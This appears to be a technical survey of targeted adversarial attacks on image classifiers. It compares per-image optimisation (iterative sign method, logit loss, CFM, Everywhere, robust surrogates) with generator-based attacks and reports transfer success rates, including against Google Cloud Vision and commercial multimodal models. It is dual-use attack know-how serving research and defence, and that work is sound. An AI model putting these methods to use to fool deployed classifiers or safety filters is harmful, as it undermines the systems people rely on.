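# Comparing generator-based and per-image targeted attacks on image classifiers

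## What a targeted attack is and the two ways to produce one

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most research in this area, the list has 1,000 labels. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit.

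An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a classifier err. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, use the term only for very slight alterations, often too slight for a person to notice. Their definition depends on the intent to cause an error, so an altered image counts as an adversarial example even if it fails and the classifier still labels it correctly.

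A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. On ImageNet, this cuts the acceptable labels from 999 to one and makes the attack much harder. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, a method made for untargeted use, in both roles. They built the images on one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on another, VGG-16. In the untargeted role, 94.1% of the images received a wrong label, but in the targeted role only 4.2% received the chosen one, even though the benchmark's standard settings allow 300 optimisation steps per image for targeted attacks and only 10 for untargeted ones. A high untargeted score is therefore very weak evidence that a method will work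 for targeted attacks.

### What the attacker knows and how much may change

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute how its output changes with each pixel. In the query-based setting, the attacker can only send images and see what the classifier returns. Wang and colleagues divide query-based attacks into score-based attacks, which use the classifier's output scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

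A transfer attack doesn't require even that. The attacker builds the image on a surrogate model, one they own or have trained, then presents it to a victim model that they can neither inspect nor query. This works because classifiers trained on similar data share some of their mistakes, but it is unreliable. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the victim the "target model", a term unrelated to the target class.

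Most work also sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so with ε = 16 a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image may change by the full 16. The largest change to any value is called the L∞ norm of the perturbation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is 16/255, which Wang and colleagues adopt as common practice.

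### One problem, two unknowns

With x for the original image, t for the target class and f for the classifier, the common problem reads:

find x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) = t.

One of the earliest attacks, L-BFGS, instead searched for the smallest change that met the requirement f(x′) = t. This measures an attack by the size of the change it needs, rather than by how often it succeeds at a fixed ε. An attack tuned for one of these measures may do poorly on the other.

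Neither version can go straight into an optimiser, because f(x′) = t is either true or false and doesn't show which changes to x′ would bring the classifier closer to predicting t. Attackers replace it with a loss ℓ, a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting t. They usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to t. Since the attacker may not have access to the victim model, they compute the loss on the surrogate, fₛ.

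A per-image attack treats the change itself as the unknown. For one given x it solves

minimise ℓ(fₛ(x + δ), t) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where δ is an array of the same size as the image. The attacker follows the surrogate's gradient for some number of steps, keeps the result and throws the working away. The next image starts from nothing.

A generator-based attack treats the weights θ of a second network, the generator G, as the unknown, and solves for them once over a large collection of images:

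minimise the average over x of ℓ(fₛ(x + G_θ(x)), t) over θ, with ‖G_θ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

Once trained, the generator computes the change to a new image in a single forward pass. The attacker no longer needs the surrogate, whereas a per-image attack uses it for every image.

A per-image search could in principle find any change that a generator outputs for an image under the same ε. On the surrogate, a perfect per-image search therefore never ends with a higher loss than a generator. Published results on white-box attacks roughly agree. Kurakin and colleagues report that the targeted iterative attack, given enough steps, almost always reaches its target class. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) reports that generators trained against the classifier Inception-v3 reached theirs on 89.1% of images, averaged over ten target classes at ε = 10. The test conditions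 differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

Any advantage generators might have must come from something other than the surrogate's loss under perfect search. Speed is the obvious candidate, but transfer is more interesting, because the change that best fools the surrogate may not be the one that best fools another model. Gu and colleagues mention that some researchers believe generators depend less on the surrogate's particular class boundaries. This might explain why generators would transfer well, but the hypothesis needs support from direct comparisons.

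### Two distinctions that the literature merges

Papers regularly use a single word for both how the attacker makes the image and whether the image must stay within ε of an original. These are separate properties, and generator-based and per-image attacks both exist with and without the ε limit.

Kurakin and colleagues describe the Iterative Target Class Method, which optimises each image separately and clips the result after every step to keep the perturbation within a size limit. It is the simplest example of a per-image attack with such a limit.

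Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, also optimise each image separately, but without starting from a photograph. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into realistic images by competing with a second network trained to tell those images from real ones. Their GAN also takes a class as input, so they can specify a handwritten 3, for example. They hold the GAN fixed and search over the random numbers, called the latent code, for a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8. The loss has a term for the wrong label, a term that keeps an auxiliary classifier's probability for 3 high, and a term that keeps the code near its random starting point so that the search does not return the same picture every time. Although a network generates the image, this is a per-image attack because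 that network was not trained to fool a classifier.

Poursaeed and colleagues train a generator to produce a change that they add to the photograph. Before adding it, they multiply it by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖), which shrinks any change with a norm above ε and leaves the others alone.

*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) trains a generator that takes a class to draw, a target class and random noise, and outputs a new image. The image doesn't have to stay close to an existing one. Training rewards the generator both for realism and for fooling the classifier.

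| | Must stay within ε of an original | No such limit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation for each image | Iterative Target Class Method, as Kurakin and colleagues describe it | Latent-code search by Song and colleagues |
| Trained generator | Generative Adversarial Perturbations by Poursaeed and colleagues | Adaptive GAN by Tsai |

The term "perturbation-based" causes the most confusion. Tsai uses it for any method that alters an existing image, including AdvGAN, an attack with a trained generator that outputs changes to photographs. Gu and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker makes the image, into "optimization-based" and "generation-based", and put AdvGAN in the second group. Both classifications are correct under their own definitions, but a reader who takes "perturbation-based" to mean "per-image" will misread Tsai's results. Wang and colleagues define generation-based attacks as those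 that train a generator, but their list includes DiffAttack, which manipulates the latent space of a diffusion model (another kind of image-producing network). From that description, DiffAttack looks closer to the search by Song and colleagues than to a trained attack generator.

An attack can alter an existing image without staying within ε. Adversarial transformation networks, an early generator-based attack, take a photograph and return an altered one, and Poursaeed and colleagues object that the method sets no fixed bound on the alteration. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) contains the same objection to an earlier generator. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2019 paper's own generator also produces an unbounded change, which a projection step then brings within ε. An attacker can add such a step to nearly any generator, so its absence from a particular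 method reveals little about generators in general.

Under a small ε, researchers can assume that a picture of a dog still looks like a dog after the attack. Without that limit, somebody has to check. Song and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful if a person still sees the source class and the classifier outputs the target, and they paid five online workers to label each image. In an untargeted test, they attacked a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that no change within ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on more than 5.8% of handwritten digits. Every image in that test fooled the classifier by construction, so their 88.8% success rate is the share of images in which the workers still recognised the intended digit. Song and colleagues point out that this result does not violate the guarantee, which covers only small changes.

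Tsai's numbers need the same care. Against a classifier hardened for a public challenge on handwritten digits, the unrestricted generator reached 64.20%, while the best listed per-image attack, held to ε = 0.3, reached 10.38%. Tsai calls the comparison somewhat unfair, but it is unfair enough that the sixfold gap is almost no evidence about how generators compare with per-image optimisation. Only the per-image attack had a limit on how far it could change an image. Tsai also printed a sample of 100 images for readers to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had used a panel of labellers. The two sides had different targets as well, because Tsai computed the listed attacks' scores from the classifier's remaining accuracy, which counted any wrong label as a success.

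### One pattern for every image

Universal perturbations don't fit neatly into this scheme. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small pattern v that changes the label of most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current v fails on one, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push that image over a class boundary, adds this change to v, and projects the sum back into the budget. With 10,000 images and a budget of 10, the resulting patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network.

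A universal perturbation is a single δ added to every image, so it requires neither a generator nor optimisation for the image under attack. In the notation above, the attacker minimises the average loss over many images, as in generator training, but solves for one δ, as in a per-image attack. Gu and colleagues show that a generator can also produce a universal perturbation if it is given a fixed block of noise instead of the photograph, because its output is then the same for every image. A universal perturbation is therefore a special case of a generator-based attack in which the change cannot depend on the image.

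Poursaeed and colleagues trained both universal patterns and image-dependent generators against Inception-v3 at ε = 10, which gives a fairly clean measure of how much adapting the perturbation to each image improves the attack. Averaged over ten target classes, the universal patterns succeeded on 52.0% of images and the image-dependent generators on 89.1%, so a fixed pattern achieved more than half of the generators' success rate, at least in the white-box setting. The rates were 63.6% and 95.0% for the target class "knot", and 62.2% and 90.6% for "teapot".

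The original universal patterns were untargeted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that these patterns pushed most images into a handful of dominant labels, whereas a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chooses. Targeted universal patterns on ImageNet arrived with generator-based methods, in work by Poursaeed and colleagues and in the concurrent *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), which penalises large changes in the training loss instead of using a rescaling step.

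### What differs before the first image

Two attacks can share the surrogate, the victim, the budget and the test images and still differ greatly in the preparation they require. A per-image attack needs the image, the surrogate and a target. A generator must first be trained on a collection of images, which takes computing time, and its results may depend on how closely that collection resembles the test images.

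The difference in target coverage is more awkward. A per-image attack can aim for any target class t without extra training. A single-target generator is trained for one class, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 generators, and Poursaeed and colleagues trained for ten classes. Conditional generators avoid this by taking the target class as an input, but one network must then learn many tasks. The usual test set, the 1,000 development images of the 2017 competition, comes with a target label for each image. These labels suit per-image attacks but are a poor fit for single-target generators. An average over ten targets with well-trained generators also measures something different from an average over the assigned labels.

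Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons across categories of attack may mislead, partly because an attack can often combine methods from several categories, and they recommend comparing within a category. This advice is sensible for ranking improvements to one kind of attack, but it does not help someone decide whether to train a generator or run a search for each image. That person needs the training data, training time and list of targets reported alongside the success rate.

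## Attacks that optimise a perturbation for each image

Nearly all per-image transfer attacks are variants of the iterative fast gradient sign method. The Iterative Target Class Method from the previous section is its targeted form. Later variants change the loss, the image given to the surrogate, or the surrogate itself.

### The iterative sign method

The attacker starts from the original image, x′₀ = x, and repeats three operations:

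1. Compute the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(fₛ(x′ᵢ), t), which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that raising the value would raise the loss, which takes the surrogate further from predicting t.
2. Move every pixel value by the same small amount α, down if its entry is positive and up if it is negative.
3. Clip the result, so that any value that has gone further than ε from the original returns to the nearest allowed value.

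In one line:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip(x′ᵢ − α · sign(∇ℓ(fₛ(x′ᵢ), t))).

Common settings are α = 2 and ε = 16. If the gradient entry for a pixel value of 120 is positive at every step, the value falls to 118, then 116, and reaches 104 after eight steps, where it stays. Any value can reach the limit set by ε in eight steps, so most of the steps in a 300-step run serve to determine which values to raise and which to lower.

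Using only the gradient's sign suits a budget that limits the largest change to any value. If the loss were linear near the image, no other step that changes each value by at most α would lower the loss further. But the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so entries of 0.5 and 0.00005 produce the same step.

Using many small steps makes a perturbation less likely to fool other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the loop with a single step of size ε, using untargeted attacks built on Inception-v3. The loop fooled Inception-v3 on every image, compared with 72.3% for the single step, but it fooled the related Inception-v4 on only 22.8%, compared with 28.2%. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the loop exploits peculiarities of the surrogate much as an overfitted model memorises its training data.

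### Momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients

Three standard additions are meant to reduce this overfitting, and each changes a different part of the update.

Momentum (MI) replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖₁, x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip(x′ᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁)).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain loop without momentum. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries because gradient sizes vary a lot between steps. In the test above, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% without lowering it on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition with momentum.

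The translation-invariant method (TI) smooths the gradient. The attacker replaces ∇ℓ with W ∗ ∇ℓ, where W is a small grid of weights and ∗ is convolution, so each entry becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. This approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image but requires computing only one gradient.

At each step, the diverse-inputs method (DI) resizes the image at random and pads its border with probability p before passing it to the surrogate. The attacker then computes the gradient through this transformation, written T. Because the resizing varies between steps, the gradients rarely reinforce a change that works only at one exact position and scale.

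Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, write the combination as

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + (W ∗ ∇ℓ) / ‖W ∗ ∇ℓ‖₁, with ∇ℓ = ∇ℓ(fₛ(T(x′ᵢ, p)), t).

Most later targeted attacks start from this combined update, but its three parts don't contribute equally. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested them separately. DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while MI alone or TI alone barely improved on the plain loop, and all three together did best. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that DI helps because its randomness changes at every step, whereas TI applies the same smoothing throughout. Earlier work had mostly tried momentum, which may partly explain why targeted transfer had looked nearly hopeless.

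### Why cross-entropy stalls

Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities after the softmax. The cross-entropy loss for target t is

ℓ = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to the target's logit gives

∂ℓ/∂zₜ = −1 + exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = pₜ − 1,

and for any other class j the derivative is pⱼ. When the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99, only 0.01 of the initial pull on its logit is left, and the other classes share a push of 0.01 between them. With two classes, the target reaches 0.99 once its logit leads by about 4.6. A per-image attack gets there early in the run.

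Zhao and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the logit loss, ℓ = −zₜ. Its derivative with respect to zₜ is −1 at every step, however confident the surrogate is.

This is the usual explanation, and it is incomplete, because the loop uses only the sign of the gradient. Applying the chain rule down to the pixels gives

∇ₓℓ = −(1 − pₜ) · Σ qⱼ (∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzⱼ), where qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ) and the sum is over all j ≠ t.

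The shrinking factor (1 − pₜ) multiplies every pixel's entry in the gradient equally. Taking the sign of the gradient removes this factor, as does the division in the momentum formula, so a small gradient alone can't stall the attack.

Shrinking gradients could still do harm, for example in implementations that leave out the division. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) prints an algorithm that adds each smoothed gradient to the running sum without division or decay. Large gradients from the first few steps then dominate the sum, and later ones a hundredth of the size can hardly change its sign.

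The other possibility is that the direction of each step matters. The weights qⱼ are largest for the classes that compete most closely with the target in the surrogate, so cross-entropy uses part of every step to lower their logits. In another network, different classes may compete with the target. The logit loss only raises zₜ.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the target's logit and its lead over the other classes rose sharply in the first few steps. The lead then levelled off at around 10, after which the highest logits all fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead kept growing.

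Two other results suggest that direction matters. Zhao and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. It has no softmax, so its gradient lacks the factor pₜ − 1, yet with ResNet-50 as surrogate it did 20% worse on average than the logit loss. They suspect this is because it also suppresses other classes. Weng and colleagues divided all logits by 100 before computing cross-entropy, which gives a gradient about a hundredth the size of the logit loss's gradient but pointing in almost the same direction. Success on DenseNet-121 was 72.3%, against 71.8% for the logit loss. Shrinking the gradient by a constant factor is therefore harmless, although this test doesn't rule out harm from a gradient that shrinks during the run.

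### Earlier attacks stopped too soon

Targeted attacks before 2020 typically ran for 20 steps or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks, which succeed quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran the combined update for up to 300 steps on the usual 1,000 test images and their assigned targets, with ε = 16 and α = 2. They compared cross-entropy, the logit loss and Po+Trip, an earlier replacement for cross-entropy. The table gives targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps for images perturbed using ResNet-50.

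| Victim | Steps | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4% | 53.0% | 63.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 17.3% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 27.3% | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| VGG-16 | 300 | 30.4% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 20 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 100 | 3.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
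| Inception-v3 | 300 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 percentage points after 20 steps and by 29.9 after 300. Stopping at 20 steps would miss most of what a per-image attack can achieve and most of the difference between the losses.

A low step limit can also reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues built images on several surrogates at once and tested them on a held-out network with a similar architecture. Po+Trip was ahead at 20 steps, averaging 56.8% to cross-entropy's 51.6%, because it improved faster at first. By 100 steps, cross-entropy was ahead, by 87.7% to 84.4%.

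Success also depends on the choice of target. When the target was the class that the network ranked second for the image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the figures were 25.1% and 52.8%. Weng and colleagues repeated this test and got almost the same figures for the logit loss, but only 77.4% and 7.0% for cross-entropy. The logit loss's advantage on hard targets therefore looks secure, but cross-entropy's advantage on easy ones does not, because the repeat reversed it.

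Zhao and colleagues concluded that a simple loop with enough steps was competitive with methods that require extra training, including a leading generator. They also compared it with the Feature Distribution Attack, a per-image method that first trains small auxiliary classifiers for each target class. Its code was not public, so they copied its published setting, which starts from random noise and has no perturbation budget. Images built on ResNet-50 reached the target on DenseNet-121 in 65.8% of cases with the Feature Distribution Attack, 69.3% with plain cross-entropy and 84.1% with the logit loss. This is weaker evidence than the table because an unbounded attack from noise differs greatly from changing a photograph by at most 16.

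Targeted transfer remained difficult. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the logit loss achieved a success rate of 11.2% on ResNet-50 after 300 steps, and with Inception-v3 it achieved 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, and counted an attack as successful if the target was among the ten labels returned. Images optimised on four surrogates together succeeded 18% of the time with the logit loss, 8% with Po+Trip and 7% with cross-entropy, though the sample was small.

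Three hundred steps has since become a common setting. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a related problem, attacks on six commercial models that handle both images and text. Going from 100 to 300 steps raised mean targeted success from 69.5% to 85.5%. The mean was 82.5% at 400 steps and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, differences of a few points may well be noise, but there was no sign of improvement beyond 300 steps.

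### Other repairs to the loss

Po+Trip came before the logit loss and addressed the same fading gradient. Its first part measures the distance between the scaled logit vector and the target in Poincaré space, a curved geometry in which distances grow without limit towards the edge of a ball. The target is very near that edge, so the gradient grows as the image approaches the target. The second part, a triplet loss, pulls the image towards the target class and away from the original one. Weng and colleagues found that the target's lead still levelled off under Po+Trip, only slightly later than under cross-entropy. This fits the table above, where Po+Trip gains almost nothing after step 100.

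Weng and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before the softmax, which they call logit calibration. In the simplest version, they divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, so T = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. If the target's lead would normally stop growing at some value v, it now stops at T × v. With a very large T, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, the other classes' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel out, and the gradient approaches that of the logit loss.

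The best value of T depends on the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, T = 5 reached 77.8%, against 71.8% for the logit loss. With VGG-16 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, it reached 6.9%, against 11.6%. To avoid choosing T, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. This fixes the rescaled gap at 1, so the target's probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and the gradient does not vanish. This adaptive version did well on all four surrogates but poorly on hard targets. For the lowest-ranked class, it reached 23.0%, against 52.4% for the logit loss.

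The benefit of calibration is less certain than the original results suggest. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, T = 5 beat the logit loss by an average of 3.7 points over the same three victims in Weng and colleagues' results. When Zeng and colleagues ran 200 steps instead of 300, the calibrated loss was ahead by 0.6 points.

Both sets of tests also included losses that act on the rival classes, but the conclusions conflict. Zhao and colleagues blame the suppression of other classes for the Carlini–Wagner loss's poor result. SupHigh, a 2023 method that Zeng and colleagues describe, suppresses the original label and other high-confidence labels. It did slightly better than the logit loss in their tests, at 40.9% against 38.6%. SupHigh keeps only the part of the extra suppression that is perpendicular to the main update, so that it doesn't work against raising the target class's score. This may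 explain why the findings differ, but neither group tested it directly.

### Making the target evidence harder to drown out

A better loss raises the surrogate's confidence in the target class. Later methods try to make the perturbation work under conditions that are absent when it is optimised on the surrogate alone, much as DI does by resizing the image.

Wei and colleagues first built perturbations for single images with the plain loop and with the combined update, then added each one to all the other images to see how universal it was. Perturbations from the combined update, which also transfer better between networks, moved more of the other images into the target class. Wei and colleagues infer that a perturbation that dominates any image it is added to is likely to dominate in another network too.

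Their Self-Universality attack (SU) seeks this property without extra images. At each step, the attacker crops a random patch covering a tenth of the original photograph, enlarges it to full size and adds the same δ to the patch and to the whole photograph. The loss has a classification term for each of the two and a term that rewards similar internal features in the surrogate:

ℓ(fₛ(x + δ), t) + ℓ(fₛ(patch + δ), t) − λ · similarity.

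Averaged over four surrogates with cross-entropy, the patch alone raised success only from 9.8% to 10.9%, while the patch and similarity term together raised it to 15.6%. Combined with the logit loss on ResNet-50, SU raised success on DenseNet-121 from 71.8% to 75.5%. SU also needs many steps. With cross-entropy on the same pair of networks, its success rate was 6.2% after 20 steps, against 27.1% for the baseline, but 54.2% after 300 steps, against 44.3%. In an independent 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that SU fooled its surrogate every time but transferred poorly to other architectures.

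Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, interfere inside the surrogate instead. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), first runs a batch of unaltered images through the surrogate and stores the outputs of its deeper layers. During the attack, each of these layers, with some probability, mixes its current output h with a stored one:

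h′ = (1 − m) · h + m · h_clean,

where the attacker draws a new mixing weight m for every channel of the layer. If h_clean comes from the same photograph, the mixture pulls the surrogate back towards the true label. If it comes from another photograph in the batch, it pulls towards that photograph's class. The perturbation has to reach the target against both kinds of opposition, which discourages it from depending on a few features that another network might not use. The attacker needs only one additional forward pass to store the features, plus a little arithmetic at each step.

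CFM improved success much more than any of the changes to the loss. Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial images made on ResNet-50 against four victims, and the average success rate was 38.6% for the logit attack and 60.9% for CFM. The difference was greatest on the hardest victims. Success rose from 9.1% to 41.4% on Inception-v3, and from 13.4% to 41.5% on Swin, a transformer whose architecture is quite different from ResNet-50's. Zeng and colleagues note that CFM is not strictly a single-image method, because it needs other images in the batch. This requirement is small compared with a generator's training set.

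### Planting the target in many places

Zeng and colleagues attribute many failures to a mismatch in attention. Using heat maps of the image regions that most affect a class score, they found that different networks rely on different regions to recognise the same target class. An attack may concentrate its evidence for "marmoset" in the lower part of a picture, while the victim network depends mostly on the lower right corner.

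The Everywhere attack places evidence for the target class t all over the image. At each step, the attacker divides the current image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine of the sixteen blocks at random. The attacker places each block in a separate image and fills the rest of that image with the dataset's mean colour, then computes one gradient that moves all nine partial images and the whole image towards t. Each block should eventually produce the target label on its own.

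The scheme works with almost any loss or other addition. Zeng and colleagues added it to six attacks and averaged targeted success over Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin. The last two columns use an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the subject of the next subsection.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With Everywhere | Robust ResNet-50 | With Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% | 26.2% | 40.8% |
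| Logit | 38.6% | 49.7% | 46.0% | 55.9% |
| Logit calibration | 39.9% | 51.3% | 47.5% | 54.6% |
| SupHigh | 40.9% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 59.9% |
| SU | 42.2% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 54.2% |
| CFM | 60.9% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 71.2% |

The logit attack's improvement from 38.6% to 49.7% is its smallest relative gain among the four ordinary surrogates. The largest is fourfold, from 2.1% to 8.4%, with Inception-v3 as surrogate. Against three other transformers, the logit attack's averages stayed below 10%, rising from 0.6% to 1.0% with the weakest surrogate.

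Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of blocks used per step. Success rose steadily at first and levelled off at about ten blocks, so their choice of nine lowers it only slightly. Grid size made little difference between 4 × 4 and 6 × 6. A 3 × 3 grid did worse, which they attribute to a lack of randomness, since it has only nine blocks and the attacker uses all of them at every step.

The attention explanation has some direct support. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its attention area covered 37.8% of ResNet-50's under cross-entropy and 64.5% with Everywhere. Success on ResNet-50 rose from 0.3% to 16.4%. That success remained low despite the greater overlap suggests that attention is one obstacle among several. Some of the gain might also come from extra computation, because all attacks ran for 200 steps but each Everywhere step sends ten images through the surrogate instead of one.

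On Google Cloud Vision, with 100 images and a robust surrogate, the logit attack succeeded 6% of the time and CFM with Everywhere succeeded 47% of the time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Everywhere did best among the targeted attacks that transform the input, on nearly all models and defences. That benchmark also describes the Input-Diversity-based Adaptive Attack, which mixes local regions of adversarial images and uses different step sizes for different regions instead of the original loop's fixed α.

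Inverse Target Gradient Competition and Spatial Distance Stretching (ITDS), from ICCV 2025, is a successor to CFM. Li, Wang and colleagues class both as competition-based attacks in *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random resizing (DI) in both, CFM averaged 46.0% over eleven victim models and ITDS 61.7%. The stretching component accounts for a good part of the gain, since adding it to CFM gave up to 54.1%. Without DI, CFM reached only 24.6%, so DI remains important even with the newer methods.

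BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averaged 58.6% in the same test and beat ITDS on VGG-16, by 90.3% to 79.3%. Combining ITDS with SIA, another image-transforming attack, raised the average from 59.7% for SIA alone to 81.9% on a smaller set of five victim networks. Li and colleagues used images that every tested network classified correctly with high average confidence, instead of the usual 1,000, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Zeng and colleagues.

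### Changing the surrogate

The methods above work around the limits of a given surrogate, but the attacker can also choose a better one, commonly by attacking several networks together. Dong and colleagues average the networks' logits, z = Σₖ wₖzₖ, and compute one loss from the result. They found that this worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the logit attack's success rate against Inception-v3 rose from 9.6% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate to 29.1% with three surrogates of different architectures.

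Another option is a surrogate that is itself slightly hard to fool. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon kept the combined update with 300 steps and varied the surrogate, the loss and the attacker's budget, ε. Their surrogates were public versions of ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained, meaning they learned from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The limit on the size of the training perturbations, measured here by Euclidean length, sets how robust the network becomes and is separate from ε. The table shows targeted success with the logit loss at ε = 16.

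| Training limit | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An ordinary surrogate is almost useless against ViT and CLIP, which are both transformers. A surrogate with a training limit of 0.1 works best against the convolutional networks, but the two transformers require a more robust one.

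Springer and colleagues explain this through features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. Ordinary networks use some patterns that tiny changes can manipulate, and these vary between networks. A slightly robust surrogate depends more on patterns that most networks share, so the attack has to alter those. A surrogate that is too robust doesn't use the fragile patterns that ordinary victims still use, so the attack doesn't alter them. As evidence, they built images to reproduce a network's internal features instead of a label. The images built from slightly robust surrogates transferred to other networks much better.

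The surrogate also changes which loss is best. At a training limit of 1, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional victims, including VGG-16 by 69.3% to 62.4%. The logit loss's advantage in 2020 therefore depended partly on the use of ordinary surrogates. Absolute numbers also vary between papers. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and the same loss, number of steps and budget, Springer and colleagues report 43.6% on Inception-v3, while Zhao and colleagues report 9.4%. Differences in the images and the exact versions of the victims may explain this gap, which is larger than most of the improvements in this literature.

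A robust surrogate improves stronger attacks less. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a robust ResNet-50 trained with a perturbation limit of only 0.01 added 7.4 points to the plain logit attack but 1.4 points to CFM with Everywhere. Using a robust surrogate also weakens the claim that per-image attacks need no training, because someone has to train the surrogate adversarially first. But the same network can be used for every target class, unlike a single-target generator.

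## Attacks that train a generator

In a generator-based attack, each gradient changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image.

### One training step

Most attack generators are convolutional networks that shrink the image to a small grid of features, process the grid and enlarge it to the original size. To train one for a single target class t, the attacker repeats these operations:

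1. Draw a batch of ordinary images. Most methods don't need their true labels.
2. Pass each image x through the generator, which outputs an array r of the same size, with no limit on its values.
3. Project r into the budget to get a perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε.
4. Pass x + δ through the surrogate, whose weights usually stay fixed, to get the logits.
5. Compute the loss, for example the cross-entropy for t, and average it over the batch.
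6. Work backwards through the surrogate and the projection to find how each generator weight affects the loss, then change the weights slightly to reduce it.

By the chain rule, the last operation computes, for each image,

∇_θ ℓ = (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓℓ.

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient that a per-image attack would follow from x + δ, and ∂δ/∂θ is the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the generator's weights. All images share these weights, so an update that improves the attack on one image also changes the perturbations for the others. Over thousands of batches, updates that help with only a few images tend to cancel out.

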